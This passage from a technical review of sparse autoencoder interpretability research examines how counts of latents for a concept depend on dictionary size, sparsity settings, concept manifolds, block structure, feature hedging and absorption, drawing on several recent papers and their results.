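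The experiment on "monster" used SAEs of six sizes, all trained on the same 50,000 changes with 32 active latents per input, and counted the latents active on at least one input.

| Dictionary size | Latents in use | Share of dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,497 | 73% |
| 4,096 | 2,228 | 54% |
| 8,192 | 3,151 | 38% |
| 16,384 | 4,488 | 27% |
| 32,768 | 6,523 | 20% |
| 65,536 | 9,228 | 14% |

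Skierś and colleagues considered this growth slow, since most of the added latents went unused, and chose the smallest dictionary for their other experiments. For a measure of complexity, however, the growth is fast. The same concept in the same model gets a count six times as high when only the dictionary size, which the researchers chose, changes. Each doubling of the dictionary multiplied the count by 1.4 to 1.5, with no sign of leveling off.

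The counting rule is the loosest possible, because a latent active once in 50,000 inputs counts as much as one active thousands of times. The count might well grow more slowly under a stricter rule. These SAEs also differ from most in that they describe changes to a word's vector rather than a model's activations on ordinary inputs.

Even at a fixed dictionary size, the ranking of concepts can change with the method used. In dictionaries of 2,048 latents, "car" used 1,880, "person" 1,854, "cat" 1,635, "dog" 1,601 and "monster" 1,425. Skierś and colleagues also applied principal component analysis to such changes and kept the components that explained enough of the variance, which gave 95 for "car", 77 for "cat", 74 for "monster", 68 for "person" and 65 for "dog". "Monster" is therefore the simplest of the five by latent count but third by component count.

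### A theory of atomic features

All of this makes it look as if the count never settles. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that it could. They start from the assumption behind SAEs, that a model's vector for an input $x$ is a sum of feature directions, and ask what follows if it is exactly true:

$$f(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + z_2(x)\,a_2 + \dots + z_M(x)\,a_M .$$

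There are $M$ directions $a_i$, called atoms. Their strengths $z_i(x)$ are never negative, and at most $K$ are above zero for any input. The atoms must also be distinct enough that no combination of up to $2K$ of them comes close to canceling out, so two different descriptions with $K$ atoms each can never produce the same vector.

Their uniqueness theorem adds a condition called richness, which requires every set of $K$ atoms to occur together on some inputs, with strengths that vary freely. Under this condition, any other dictionary that meets the same requirements and reproduces every vector exactly needs at least $K$ active latents on some inputs, however large it is. If it has fewer than $M$ latents, it needs at least $2K$ active latents on some inputs. If it has exactly $M$ latents and uses at most $K$ at a time, it must be the original dictionary in a different order.

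The color and shape example shows why a larger dictionary can't represent objects exactly with fewer active latents when feature strengths vary freely. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" vary this way, the vectors for blue squares fill part of a plane. With one active latent per object, each latent can represent only points along a single line, and no finite number of lines can fill a plane. The nine combined latents worked earlier because every blue square had the same ratio of blueness to squareness. When that ratio varies, only the six separate latents are still exact.

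This is a good reply to the example, but it relies on exact reconstruction, whereas SAEs trade some accuracy for sparsity. Till had also considered varying proportions, and suspected that a wide SAE would just learn several versions of the same combination, one for each common proportion. Richness is also a demanding condition. It fails even in the example, where no object is both red and blue, and real text surely has many features that never occur together.

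### What smaller dictionaries should find

Real SAEs are approximate and probably have fewer latents than the model has atoms. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result, the *recovery principle*, which doesn't need every combination to occur. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, with the atoms numbered from the most common to the rarest. The total frequency of the atoms for which a dictionary of $m$ latents has no room is

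$$T(m) = p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + \dots + p_M .$$

If an SAE uses $K$ active latents and its error is within a constant factor of the best possible, it recovers every atom for which $p_i \ge C\,T(m)$, where the constant $C$ doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. Enlarging the dictionary shrinks $T(m)$, so the set of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows to include rarer atoms without losing any.

The theorem requires that each atom sometimes appears without any given other atom. Peng and colleagues explain why with the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. That person might invent a single word for the pair, but would then need a second word, meaning "without the sidewalk", to describe a tree on its own. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" cover more situations without requiring a larger vocabulary.

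If the frequencies fall off as $1/i^2$, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary size, so quadrupling the dictionary size only doubles that number. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the guarantee covers.

A third theorem covers hierarchies, where a broad parent feature is present whenever one of its narrower children is. Under the theorem, a large enough SAE has a latent for the parent and one for each child, each activating on the same inputs as its feature. This contradicts the usual account of splitting, in which the broad latent disappears permanently.

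### Testing the predictions

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for use in search. The models were Google's Gemini embedding model and Nemotron, which is based on Llama. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million vectors from each model, and allowed more active latents in the larger SAEs, from 32 up to 128.

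The theory predicts that many latents in a small SAE will have a match in every larger one. In the SAEs with 4,096 entries, 73% of latents for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries. A match meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 45°). When Peng and colleagues compared which inputs activated the latents instead of their directions, the figures were 60% and 66%. In the larger dictionaries, latents that were active more often were much more likely to persist, as the recovery principle implies.

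SAEs trained on different data should also share latents for whatever is common in both datasets. Across five training sets, 26% to 59% of SAE directions matched. For principal component analysis, the median match was 1% and the maximum was 15%, so similarity between the datasets is unlikely to explain the SAE result.

One prediction is that some parent features will vanish and then return as the dictionary grows. Peng and colleagues explain this with a "pet" feature that has "cat" and "dog" as children. An SAE with one latent for this family learns a blend that is active for all pets. With two latents, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no latent covers pets in general. With three, it can learn "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately, so the general latent returns. The number of latents counted for "pet" would go from 1 to 2 and back to 1.

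Words that start with "a" followed this pattern in the Gemini SAEs. For each dictionary, Peng and colleagues found the latent that best identified such words and measured how many words with each two-letter beginning it caught:

| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents had replaced a general one for most words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as". The largest dictionary had both the narrower latents and a general one. Across word beginnings, city locations and species classification, single latents matched categories best on average at one of the two largest dictionary sizes, whether the categories were broad or narrow.

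But the number of active latents also changed with dictionary size. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same 128 active latents as the largest, the dip in the middle disappeared. They concluded that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents. The pet example suggests why, since an SAE that can activate only one latent per input has to represent "pet plus cat" with a single latent, no matter how many latents it has. For the same reason, Peng and colleagues suspect that the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, which have clusters of similar latents for places in San Francisco, are too sparse. The GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained may also be too sparse, since L0 hardly increased with dictionary size.

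### If the theory is right

Counts would then converge on a fixed value. In a large enough dictionary with the right number of active latents, a classifier would need one latent for "blue" and two for "blue square", and adding latents to the dictionary wouldn't change those counts. An analyst could check a count by training larger SAEs and seeing whether the counted latents persist.

That check would often fail at present. If each latent independently had a 70% chance of persisting, a concept with five latents would keep all five only 17% of the time. Persistence was even lower in dictionaries of 32,768 latents, at 49% for Gemini and 39% for Nemotron, even though there were only two larger dictionaries to match. Rarer concepts need larger dictionaries before their atoms appear, so their counts would be the last to stabilize.

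Not every counting rule would benefit. The largest Gemini SAE has a latent for food, a narrower one for potatoes and a still narrower one for hash browns. A classifier might recognize food using only the first. A count of every latent active on at least one example, as in the "monster" experiment, would rise with each new latent for a potato dish. And if most everyday concepts had their own atom, the classifier's count would be 1 for nearly all of them. It would separate single atoms from combinations, but it wouldn't rank the atoms by complexity.

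It is also far from settled whether the largest dictionaries contain atoms. Peng and colleagues took a latent from a small SAE that responds to various senses of "transform" and broke it down into 17 directions from their largest SAE, including directions for the Transformers films and for electrical transformers. Leask and colleagues had done the reverse, describing the latents of a large SAE as combinations of those in a small one. Both breakdowns are readable, so writing one dictionary in terms of another doesn't show which is more basic. Peng and colleagues have one piece of evidence that the larger dictionary is. At 131,072 latents, the directions for words starting with "a" and for words starting with "a" and a particular second letter were almost perpendicular, as expected if they no longer shared a component. Their median similarity was 0.01, compared with 0.14 at 32,768 latents.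 But the larger SAE also had twice as many active latents, so width may not be the cause.

Peng and colleagues also generated artificial data built from atoms and trained SAEs on it with the correct number of active latents. In the setting they describe in most detail, between 92% and 99% of latents persisted on average, judged by which inputs activated them and with a stricter threshold than for the real models. The 60% and 66% for the real models are well below that. The gap might arise because the real models have a longer tail of rare atoms, or because the SAEs had the wrong number of active latents, which nobody knows how to set for a real model. The theory might also be only partly true.

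The tests also cover only embedding models. Most SAE research, including the work on GPT-2 and Claude, studies a language model's activations on single tokens. Peng and colleagues call extending the tests to these activations a natural next step.

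## Concepts that vary continuously

In the theory of atomic features, each feature is one direction that can be present more or less strongly. Some concepts vary in other ways. Wednesday lies between Tuesday and Thursday, colors differ in hue and lightness, and a character's position in a line of text ranges from the first column to the last. A model can represent such a concept as a curve or surface in activation space, with similar values close together. Researchers call this a *concept manifold*. An SAE may then cover the manifold with many latents, each active on one patch of it. The number of latents depends on the size of the patches as well as on the concept.

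In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for these shapes in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. They collected texts that differed mainly in one quantity, such as the temperature outside or a person's age, and plotted the model's activations along the few directions in which they varied most. Days of the week formed a circle, years a helix, and colors a bowl-shaped surface. The shapes also affect the model's output. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's next-word probabilities changed smoothly with it.

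### How many latents a circle takes

Suppose a concept's vectors lie on a circle of radius 1 around the origin. An SAE covers the circle with $m$ latents whose directions are evenly spaced, and only one can be active at a time. Neighboring directions are $2\pi/m$ apart, so no point is more than $\pi/m$ from the nearest one. If that angle is $\theta$, the best reconstruction has length $\cos\theta$ and misses the point by a distance of $\sin\theta$. The worst relative squared error is therefore

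$$\sin^2(\pi/m).$$

Keeping the error below 10% takes 10 latents, and keeping it below 1% takes 32, for the same circle.

Covering the surface of a sphere takes more latents. Each latent covers a round cap, and the total area of the caps must be at least the area of the sphere, which sets a minimum number of latents.

| Largest error allowed | Latents for a circle | Latents for a sphere's surface |
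|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | at least 39 |
| 1% | 32 | at least 399 |
| 0.1% | 100 | at least 3,999 |

When the allowed error $\epsilon$ is small, each patch has a radius of about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Covering an $r$-dimensional surface then takes a number of patches proportional to $\epsilon^{-r/2}$, where $r$ is 1 for a curve and 2 for an ordinary surface. The count therefore depends on both the concept's dimension and the SAE's resolution. A count of 32 could come from a circle with an error of 1% or a sphere with an error of at least 12%.

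If a concept takes only a few values, there is a natural limit to how many latents are useful for representing it. Seven latents can reconstruct seven points exactly, one for each day of the week. But if the vector for a day also shifts with the time of day, there are points in between, and adding latents to divide the range more finely keeps reducing the error.

The calculation also depends on allowing only one active latent at a time. If two can be active together, three directions 120° apart reconstruct the whole circle exactly, because every point lies on one of them or between two. This change reduces the count from 32 to 3 and removes the remaining error.

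### Splitting as a covering number

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn this kind of calculation into a definition of feature splitting. They consider a feature whose vectors have length $t$ and lie in a $d$-dimensional subspace, and allow at most $k$ directions to be active for it at once. The *covering number* $L^{(k)}(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of directions that can reconstruct every one of these vectors to within a distance $\varepsilon$. The feature splits if this number is greater than $k$, since different vectors must then use different sets of directions. For $k$ smaller than $d$, they prove that

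$$L^{(k)}(\varepsilon) \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$.

The proof compares volumes. Any $k$ directions span a flat slice of the subspace, and the fraction of the sphere within $\varepsilon$ of that slice shrinks like $(\varepsilon/t)^{d-k}$. $N$ directions give at most about $N^k$ slices, which together must cover the feature to within $\varepsilon$. For a four-dimensional feature, halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the bound on $N$ by 8 if one direction can be active, by 2 if two can, and by about 1.3 if three can. If four can be active, four directions are enough to reconstruct the feature exactly.

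For a circle with one active direction, the bound grows as $1/\varepsilon$, in line with the calculation above, where the error is the square of a distance. Dalili and Mahdavi let activations be negative, so one of their directions replaces two ordinary latents, and 16 directions would be enough for an error of 1%. The theorem also requires the feature to fill at least a small region of the sphere in its subspace. The bound therefore doesn't apply to a helix, which winds through three dimensions without filling such a region.

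The covering number is the number of directions needed, but training may produce more. Dalili and Mahdavi show that with the usual sparsity penalty, provided it is not too strong, adding any new direction within the subspace lowers the loss, even if the existing directions already span it. The new direction reduces the penalty, as combined latents such as "blue square" do. On the circle, further reductions soon become small. If the SAE reconstructs each point exactly from its two neighboring latents, the average penalty is $1.27\lambda$ with 4 latents, $1.05\lambda$ with 8 and $1.006\lambda$ with 24, and it can never fall below $\lambda$. Dalili and Mahdavi's result assumes the best possible activation values for every input and doesn't cover Top-K SAEs, which have no such penalty.

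### Competition with rarer features

A real dictionary has a limited number of latents, so covering a surface more finely leaves fewer for everything else. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, studied this trade-off. They first trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly until the circle had dozens of latents. They then modeled training as a problem of allocation. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is present, and let $L_i(n_i)$ be the loss on it when it has $n_i$ latents. A dictionary of $N$ latents minimizes

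$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

If every feature needs only one latent, the best dictionary covers the $N$ most common features. When features are surfaces, the best dictionary may give a common feature another latent instead of covering a rare one. A latent that lowers the loss by 0.001 on a feature present in a tenth of all inputs reduces the average loss as much as one that lowers it by 1 on a feature present in one input in 10,000.

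The outcome depends on two rates. Michaud and colleagues let the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and the loss on each feature fall as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of latents assigned to it. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, extra latents on a surface soon stop being useful, and the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the number of features found grows as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary 100 times as large finds about 25 times as many features. They also simulated a case in which only the most common feature was a surface and every other feature needed one latent. A dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features, and about 97 million latents went to the surface.

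In this model, the best allocation gives each feature a number of latents proportional to $p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$, so common features get more latents than rare ones of the same shape. The error on the circle above falls roughly as $1/m^2$, which corresponds to $\beta = 2$. If one of two identical circles is ten times as common as the other, it should therefore get about 2.2 times as many latents. The more common circle would look more complex by feature count, although the two differ only in how often they occur.

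It is uncertain whether real SAEs behave this way. Every vector on the circle has the same length, but a real feature probably varies in intensity too. When Michaud and colleagues let the lengths vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle. They consider this the strongest argument that surfaces don't cause serious trouble in practice.

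Flat boundaries probably explain the change. A ReLU latent that is active on a vector of length 0.5 must also be active on vectors of length 2 across an arc of at least 151°, so it can't be limited to a narrow patch at every length. Michaud and colleagues got the same result with JumpReLU, which also uses fixed thresholds. The argument is weaker for Top-K SAEs, which they didn't test, because lengthening a vector scales all the latents' values by the same factor (apart from any offsets), so the same latent can stay among the top K at every length.

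Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of finely divided surfaces in real dictionaries. With 32 latents on a circle, neighboring directions would have a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, few latents had a neighbor that close. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbor above 0.97, but in the one they examined, all of these neighbors were inactive over more than 250 million tokens. This is evidence against very fine division, but it doesn't rule out coarser division, which would not produce such similar directions.

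### What trained SAEs do

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold. In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents spans the subspace that contains the manifold, and the whole group is active at every point. A circle takes about two latents, because its plane has two dimensions. In *shattering*, each latent is active on its own patch, as in the circle calculation, and a larger manifold takes more latents even if its dimension is the same. In *dilution*, several latents are active at each point and their patches overlap, so the total number of latents can be many times the number of dimensions.

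Top-K SAEs were first tested on artificial data with 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, with four shapes present at a time. The SAEs captured the shapes best with an intermediate number of active latents. With too few, unrelated shapes shared latents, and with too many, several redundant latents covered each region.

Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs for Llama, with about 33,000 or 66,000 latents. For each manifold, they selected latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. On average, the explained variance kept rising well after the number of selected latents exceeded the number of dimensions that the manifold occupies. They conclude that these SAEs are in the dilution regime. For the manifold of years, some latents were active every ten years and tracked the final digit, while others tracked the decade.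 Counting these latents doesn't give the number of patches on the curve, because the same year belongs to several overlapping patches.

The manifold's shape was more stable across SAE designs than the individual latents. The latents matched poorly, but when Bhalla and colleagues compared the SAEs only on points from one manifold, the SAEs' activations agreed closely. Two analysts could therefore get different feature counts from SAEs that preserve the same geometry.

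Dalili and Mahdavi counted the latents for months in a published SAE for the language model Mistral 7B, in which the months form a ring. They found 77 latents that were active on at least 20% of the occurrences of at least one month name and on fewer than 1% of other tokens. Twelve of these contributed most to the ring, but they accounted for only 28% of the 77 latents' total activation on month names. The feature count for "month" is therefore 12 if it includes only the main contributors to the ring, and 77 if it includes all the selected latents.

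### Counting groups instead

If many latents represent one manifold, one fix is to count groups of latents instead. Bhalla and colleagues found such groups after training by estimating which latents tend to activate together or exclude each other once the influence of all the others is removed. For days, colors and temperature, this method separated the latents of different concepts well, whereas comparing the latents' directions did not. It also revealed a manifold they had not been looking for, which represents the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. But they call such grouping a workaround, because latents that respond to several things make the groups less distinct.

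The alternative is to build the groups into the SAE. Dalili and Mahdavi's design gives each group several directions and switches the whole group on or off, without penalizing the individual values inside it. In Mistral 7B, selecting month features with the same rule gave 77 ordinary latents but 8 of these groups. One group contained the complete ring of months in calendar order.

They also tested the design on artificial data made from 256 features, four of which were present at a time. Each feature had between 1 and 16 dimensions. The table shows the average number of latents or groups needed to account for 90% of a feature. The limits on active latents apply to the whole input, and every direction in an active group counts toward them.

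| SAE | 1 dimension | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K, 64 active latents | 2.0 | 8.1 | 17.9 | 25.9 | 31.8 |
| Top-K, 32 active latents | 2.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 646.8 |
| Groups of 16, 64 active | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Groups of 8, 32 active | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

With 64 active latents, the ordinary feature count is about twice the number of dimensions, because latents can't be negative and each dimension needs one latent for its positive side and another for its negative side. Here the count measures a property of the feature. With 32 active latents, the count rises to 647 for the largest features, and the SAE explains only 47% of their variance. An analyst who saw only the count might think the feature was extremely complex, but the poor reconstruction would be a reason to doubt that.

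### Blocks in vision models

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on the vision model DINOv3. Their *block-sparse featurizers* divide the dictionary into blocks of $b$ directions and keep only the $k$ blocks with the strongest response. A block size of 1 gives an ordinary SAE. To compare block sizes, they calculated the description length, which is the number of bits needed to transmit an activation at a fixed error.

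Much of the reduction in description length comes from using fewer bits to identify the active entries. Identifying 32 active latents out of 16,384 takes about 330 bits. If the same latents form 4,096 blocks of four, identifying 8 active blocks takes only about 81 bits. Larger blocks also add to the description, which has to include a value for every direction in an active block. Even so, blocks of more than one direction gave shorter descriptions than ordinary SAEs at every dictionary size and number of active blocks that Fel and colleagues tested, and blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest.

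A single block can also represent a manifold that had looked like many features. Earlier researchers had found neurons in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, that each detect curves at certain angles, and SAEs had divided the angles among separate latents. Fel and colleagues found one block that was active for curves at every angle, so curve orientation counts as one unit if we count blocks.

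### Choosing the block size

That count still depends on the block size the analyst chooses. In the table of artificial features, a 12-dimensional feature takes one block of 16 directions but two blocks of 8. A concept splits again if the block is smaller than its subspace, while a larger block has room for several concepts. In GPT-2, one of Dalili and Mahdavi's blocks of six directions responds to days, months, years and seasons, so each of these would have a count of one, and so would all four together.

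Description length does not settle the choice of block size, because the best size became smaller as the dictionary grew. Description length also requires an error tolerance, which Fel and colleagues based on particular tasks. Image classification worked almost as well when the activations lost 20% of their variance, while depth estimation allowed a loss of only about 10%.

Another option is to use large blocks and measure how many dimensions each one uses. Fel and colleagues found an average of about three in DINOv3, even when they allowed 16. This measure depends less on the block size, but it can count too many dimensions. When Dalili and Mahdavi added a penalty that discourages groups from using unnecessary dimensions, groups matched to one-dimensional features still used 4.2 on average. The number of dimensions is also not the same as the number of ways a concept can vary. The orientation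 of a curve is a single angle, but the InceptionV1 block spread 89% of its variance over three separate planes, or six dimensions.

The description-length results are also limited to images. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would fit language poorly, because concepts there may form hierarchies or change over the course of a text.

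## Sparsity settings and absorption

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that there is a correct value for L0, the number of latents active on an input, and that SAEs trained with a different value learn latents that mix several features. Researchers usually treat L0 as a compromise between shorter descriptions, which need fewer active latents, and better reconstruction, which needs more, and they accept any reasonable value in between. If the paper is right, many feature counts come from dictionaries whose latents don't match the model's features.

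Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's evidence starts with artificial data, where they know the features. Their smallest test had five features with perpendicular directions, each present on 40% of inputs, so the correct L0 was 2. One feature, A, tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all the features exactly. They then started an SAE from this correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. (They used BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activation values across a whole batch of inputs, so the average per input can be a fraction.) The latents for the other four features each took on some of A's direction. When they changed the data so that A tended to be absent when the others were present, the four latents each took on a negative component of A's direction instead.

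If an analyst counts every latent whose direction has a component along A, this change raises A's count from 1 to 5, even though the features are the same and L0 fell by only a tenth. Negative components could be especially common in language models, because most pairs of topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a small negative amount of Harry Potter.

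The mixing happens because it improves reconstruction. An SAE that can't activate a latent for every feature present reconstructs its input better if each active latent also includes a little of the features that usually occur with its own. In a larger test with 50 features and a correct L0 of 11, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary limited to the same L0. So researchers who choose between SAEs by comparing reconstruction at a low L0 would reject the correct one.

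Too high an L0 also led to mixing, but it did less damage. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, whereas with an L0 of 5 every latent was affected. An SAE whose L0 was lowered from 20 to 11 during training learned the right features, while one whose L0 was raised from 2 to 11 did not fully recover.

### Looking for the right L0

In a real model nobody knows how many features are present on a token, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect test. They take a batch of activation vectors, subtract the decoder's offset, and project each vector onto each latent's direction. Most features are absent from any given input, so most projections should be close to zero if every latent stands for one feature, and more will be large if the latents are mixtures. The score is the projection at a fixed rank in the sorted list, at most about halfway down. An analyst trains SAEs with many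 L0 values and looks for the L0 with the lowest score. On the artificial data with 50 features, the lowest score was at the correct L0 of 11.

For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK SAEs with about 33,000 latents had the lowest score at an L0 of 200 to 250. Most public SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked up have an L0 below 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also ran k-sparse probes on the more than 100 classification tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, and the probes worked best at about the L0 where the score was lowest. This agreement is useful support for the score because the probes use labeled examples and the score doesn't.

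The score doesn't always have a clear minimum. At layer 5 it stayed low across a wide range of higher L0 values that included its minimum, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso relied on the L0 just before the score rises sharply at the low end, which was around 200. This makes the test better at detecting an L0 that is too low than one that is too high.

There may also be no single correct L0. At an L0 of 750, most projections were even closer to zero than at 200, but a separate group was very large. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others. If so, the feature counts for two concepts in the same dictionary can be distorted in different ways, and no choice of L0 would fix both.

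### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that a dictionary with too few latents in total produces the same kind of mixing, called *hedging*. When two features are correlated and only one has a latent, that latent takes on part of the other feature.

The smallest case has one latent and two features, a parent and a child, with perpendicular directions of length 1. Suppose the parent is present alone on 30% of inputs and together with the child on another 10%. If the latent points exactly along the parent, the average squared error is 0.1, all from the missing child. Tilting the latent about 17° towards the child makes the reconstruction slightly worse when the parent is alone and much better when both are present, and the average error falls to 0.07. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this, because the child never appears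 without the parent and the tilt doesn't make the latent active any more often.

For features that are merely correlated, a strong enough sparsity penalty can prevent hedging. If the features tend to exclude each other, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other, and the penalty doesn't prevent this. When the features were independent, the latent learned one of them cleanly, but the decoder bias included some of the other.

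To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training both it and a copy without the new latents. If the old latents had contained parts of features that now have their own latents, their directions should change along those of the new latents. The old latents changed more along these directions than along random ones at every width from 128 to 65,536, and the effect was much larger at widths of 4,096 and below. L0 affected this measure much less than width did.

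In one case, a single latent was added to a dictionary of 8,192. The new latent responded to links to CSS files, which set the style of a web page. The old latent that changed the most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links. The latent that appeared to represent "rel" had therefore been partly representing CSS, so counting it as one feature for "rel" would have meant counting a mixture of the two.

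### Why general latents develop exceptions

A wider dictionary reduces hedging but makes absorption more likely. In a simple example, the parent feature is "starts with S" and the child feature is the word "short". Their directions, $p$ and $c$, are perpendicular and have length 1. The child never occurs without the parent, so an input is either $p$ (some other word that starts with S) or $p + c$ (the word "short").

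If each feature has its own latent, both latents are active on "short" and the usual penalty is $2\lambda$. If the second latent instead points halfway between $p$ and $c$, it reconstructs "short" by itself with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, and the penalty falls to about $1.41\lambda$. The parent latent then has to be inactive on "short", or it would add $p$ a second time. The encoder can do this by computing $(p - c)\cdot x$ for the parent latent, which gives 1 on the other S words and 0 on "short". The parent latent then represents "starts with S, except in the word *short*".

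A combined latent such as "blue square" improves sparsity by the same amount, but the dictionary needs it in addition to separate latents for blue and square, which also occur on their own. Absorption requires no extra latent because the dictionary never has to represent "short" without its first letter. One latent for the word and one for the letter are enough with or without absorption.

Training can also get there gradually. If the child's latent takes on a fraction $\delta$ of the parent's direction, and the parent latent's activation on "short" falls to $1 - \delta$, the reconstruction remains exact and the summed activation is

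$$1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$ as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, who named the effect, give a similar proof in which the merged direction can be longer than 1, so the sum falls all the way to 1.

They also trained an SAE with four latents on artificial data with four features. When the features were independent, it learned all four correctly. When one feature occurred only alongside a parent feature, the parent's latent developed this kind of exception, while the two unrelated features were unaffected. Absorption can therefore occur even when there is a latent for every feature.

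### Measuring absorption with first letters

First letters are a convenient test because we know in advance which words start with each letter. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that showed a few solved examples and then asked for the first letter of a word. They recorded the model's activations on that word, trained a linear probe for each letter, and looked for matching latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs.

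One SAE with 16,000 latents had a clear latent for "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81, but it was inactive on the word "short", even though the probe detected the first letter and the model could name it. A latent for variants of "short" was active instead. Its direction had only about a fifth of the main latent's similarity to the probe, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed about as much along the probe's direction. Setting this latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than setting any other latent to zero. This effect disappeared when the part of the latent along the probe's direction was removed first. The "short" latent therefore supplied the information that the word starts with S.

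To measure how often this happens, they followed these steps for each letter:

1. Find the letter's main latents with a k-sparse probe, adding a latent only if it raises the F1 by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are inactive.
3. Estimate how much setting each active latent to zero would lower the model's score for the correct letter, relative to the average score for the other letters.
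4. Count the word as absorbed if one latent has a much larger effect than any other and its direction is at least slightly similar to the probe's.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the linear probe classifies correctly. It was higher in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including Top-K SAEs for Llama 3.2 1B. They consider the measure an underestimate because it misses words for which several latents share the parent's role and words on which the main latent is only weakened. The measure also doesn't work in the last third of the model, where attention has already moved the letter information from the word to the end of the prompt.

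With a low L0, the letter latents tended to activate only on words with the right letter but to miss many of them. With a high L0, they activated on most of the right words and many wrong ones. This helps explain why joint-activation counts rose with L0 in the experiments on photographs and reviews.

The best match for first letters was at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. This is well below the 200 to 250 that *Sparse but Wrong* recommends for a middle layer of the same model. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because the SAEs differ in design and width and the best value also varied by letter. But an L0 that suits a dictionary as a whole may not be right for counting the features of a particular concept.

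### What absorption does to a count

If $m$ latents have absorbed "starts with S" for particular words, the concept's full count rises from 1 to $1 + m$. A rule that looks only at the top latent still returns 1. The rule that requires a gain of 0.03 also returns 1. For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally common S words. The main latent is active on 800 of them and on nothing else, and each of the other 200 has its own latent.

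| Counting rule | Count for "starts with S" |
|---|---|
| Top latent only | 1 |
| Add latents while F1 rises by more than 0.03 | 1 |
| Smallest group that reaches an F1 of 0.95 | 106 |
| All latents that carry the letter | 201 |
| Active on every example | 0 |

The main latent alone has an F1 of 0.89, and each additional latent raises it by less than 0.001. The second rule therefore stops immediately, even though the main latent misses a fifth of the words. A careful analyst would notice that the F1 is short of a perfect 1, but could not detect the problem from the count alone.

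The number of absorbing latents, $m$, depends on how many latents the dictionary has for specific cases of the concept. A wider dictionary can have latents for more words, so $m$ can grow while the model and the concept stay the same. Absorption also affects general concepts more than specific ones. Many common words start with S, and each can get its own latent, whereas the word "short" has few common subtypes. "Short" may even get a lower count, since one latent now represents both the word and its first letter.

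Intervention counts are also hard to interpret. Removing the concept "starts with S" from the model would mean setting all 201 latents to zero, but 200 of them also represent individual words. The result would mix the effects of losing the letter and losing the words.

### What an optimal dictionary can contain

Dorrell (2026) proves in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that better training can't fix absorption, at least under the usual penalty. Dorrell ignores the encoder, assumes the best possible activation values for every input, and derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet.

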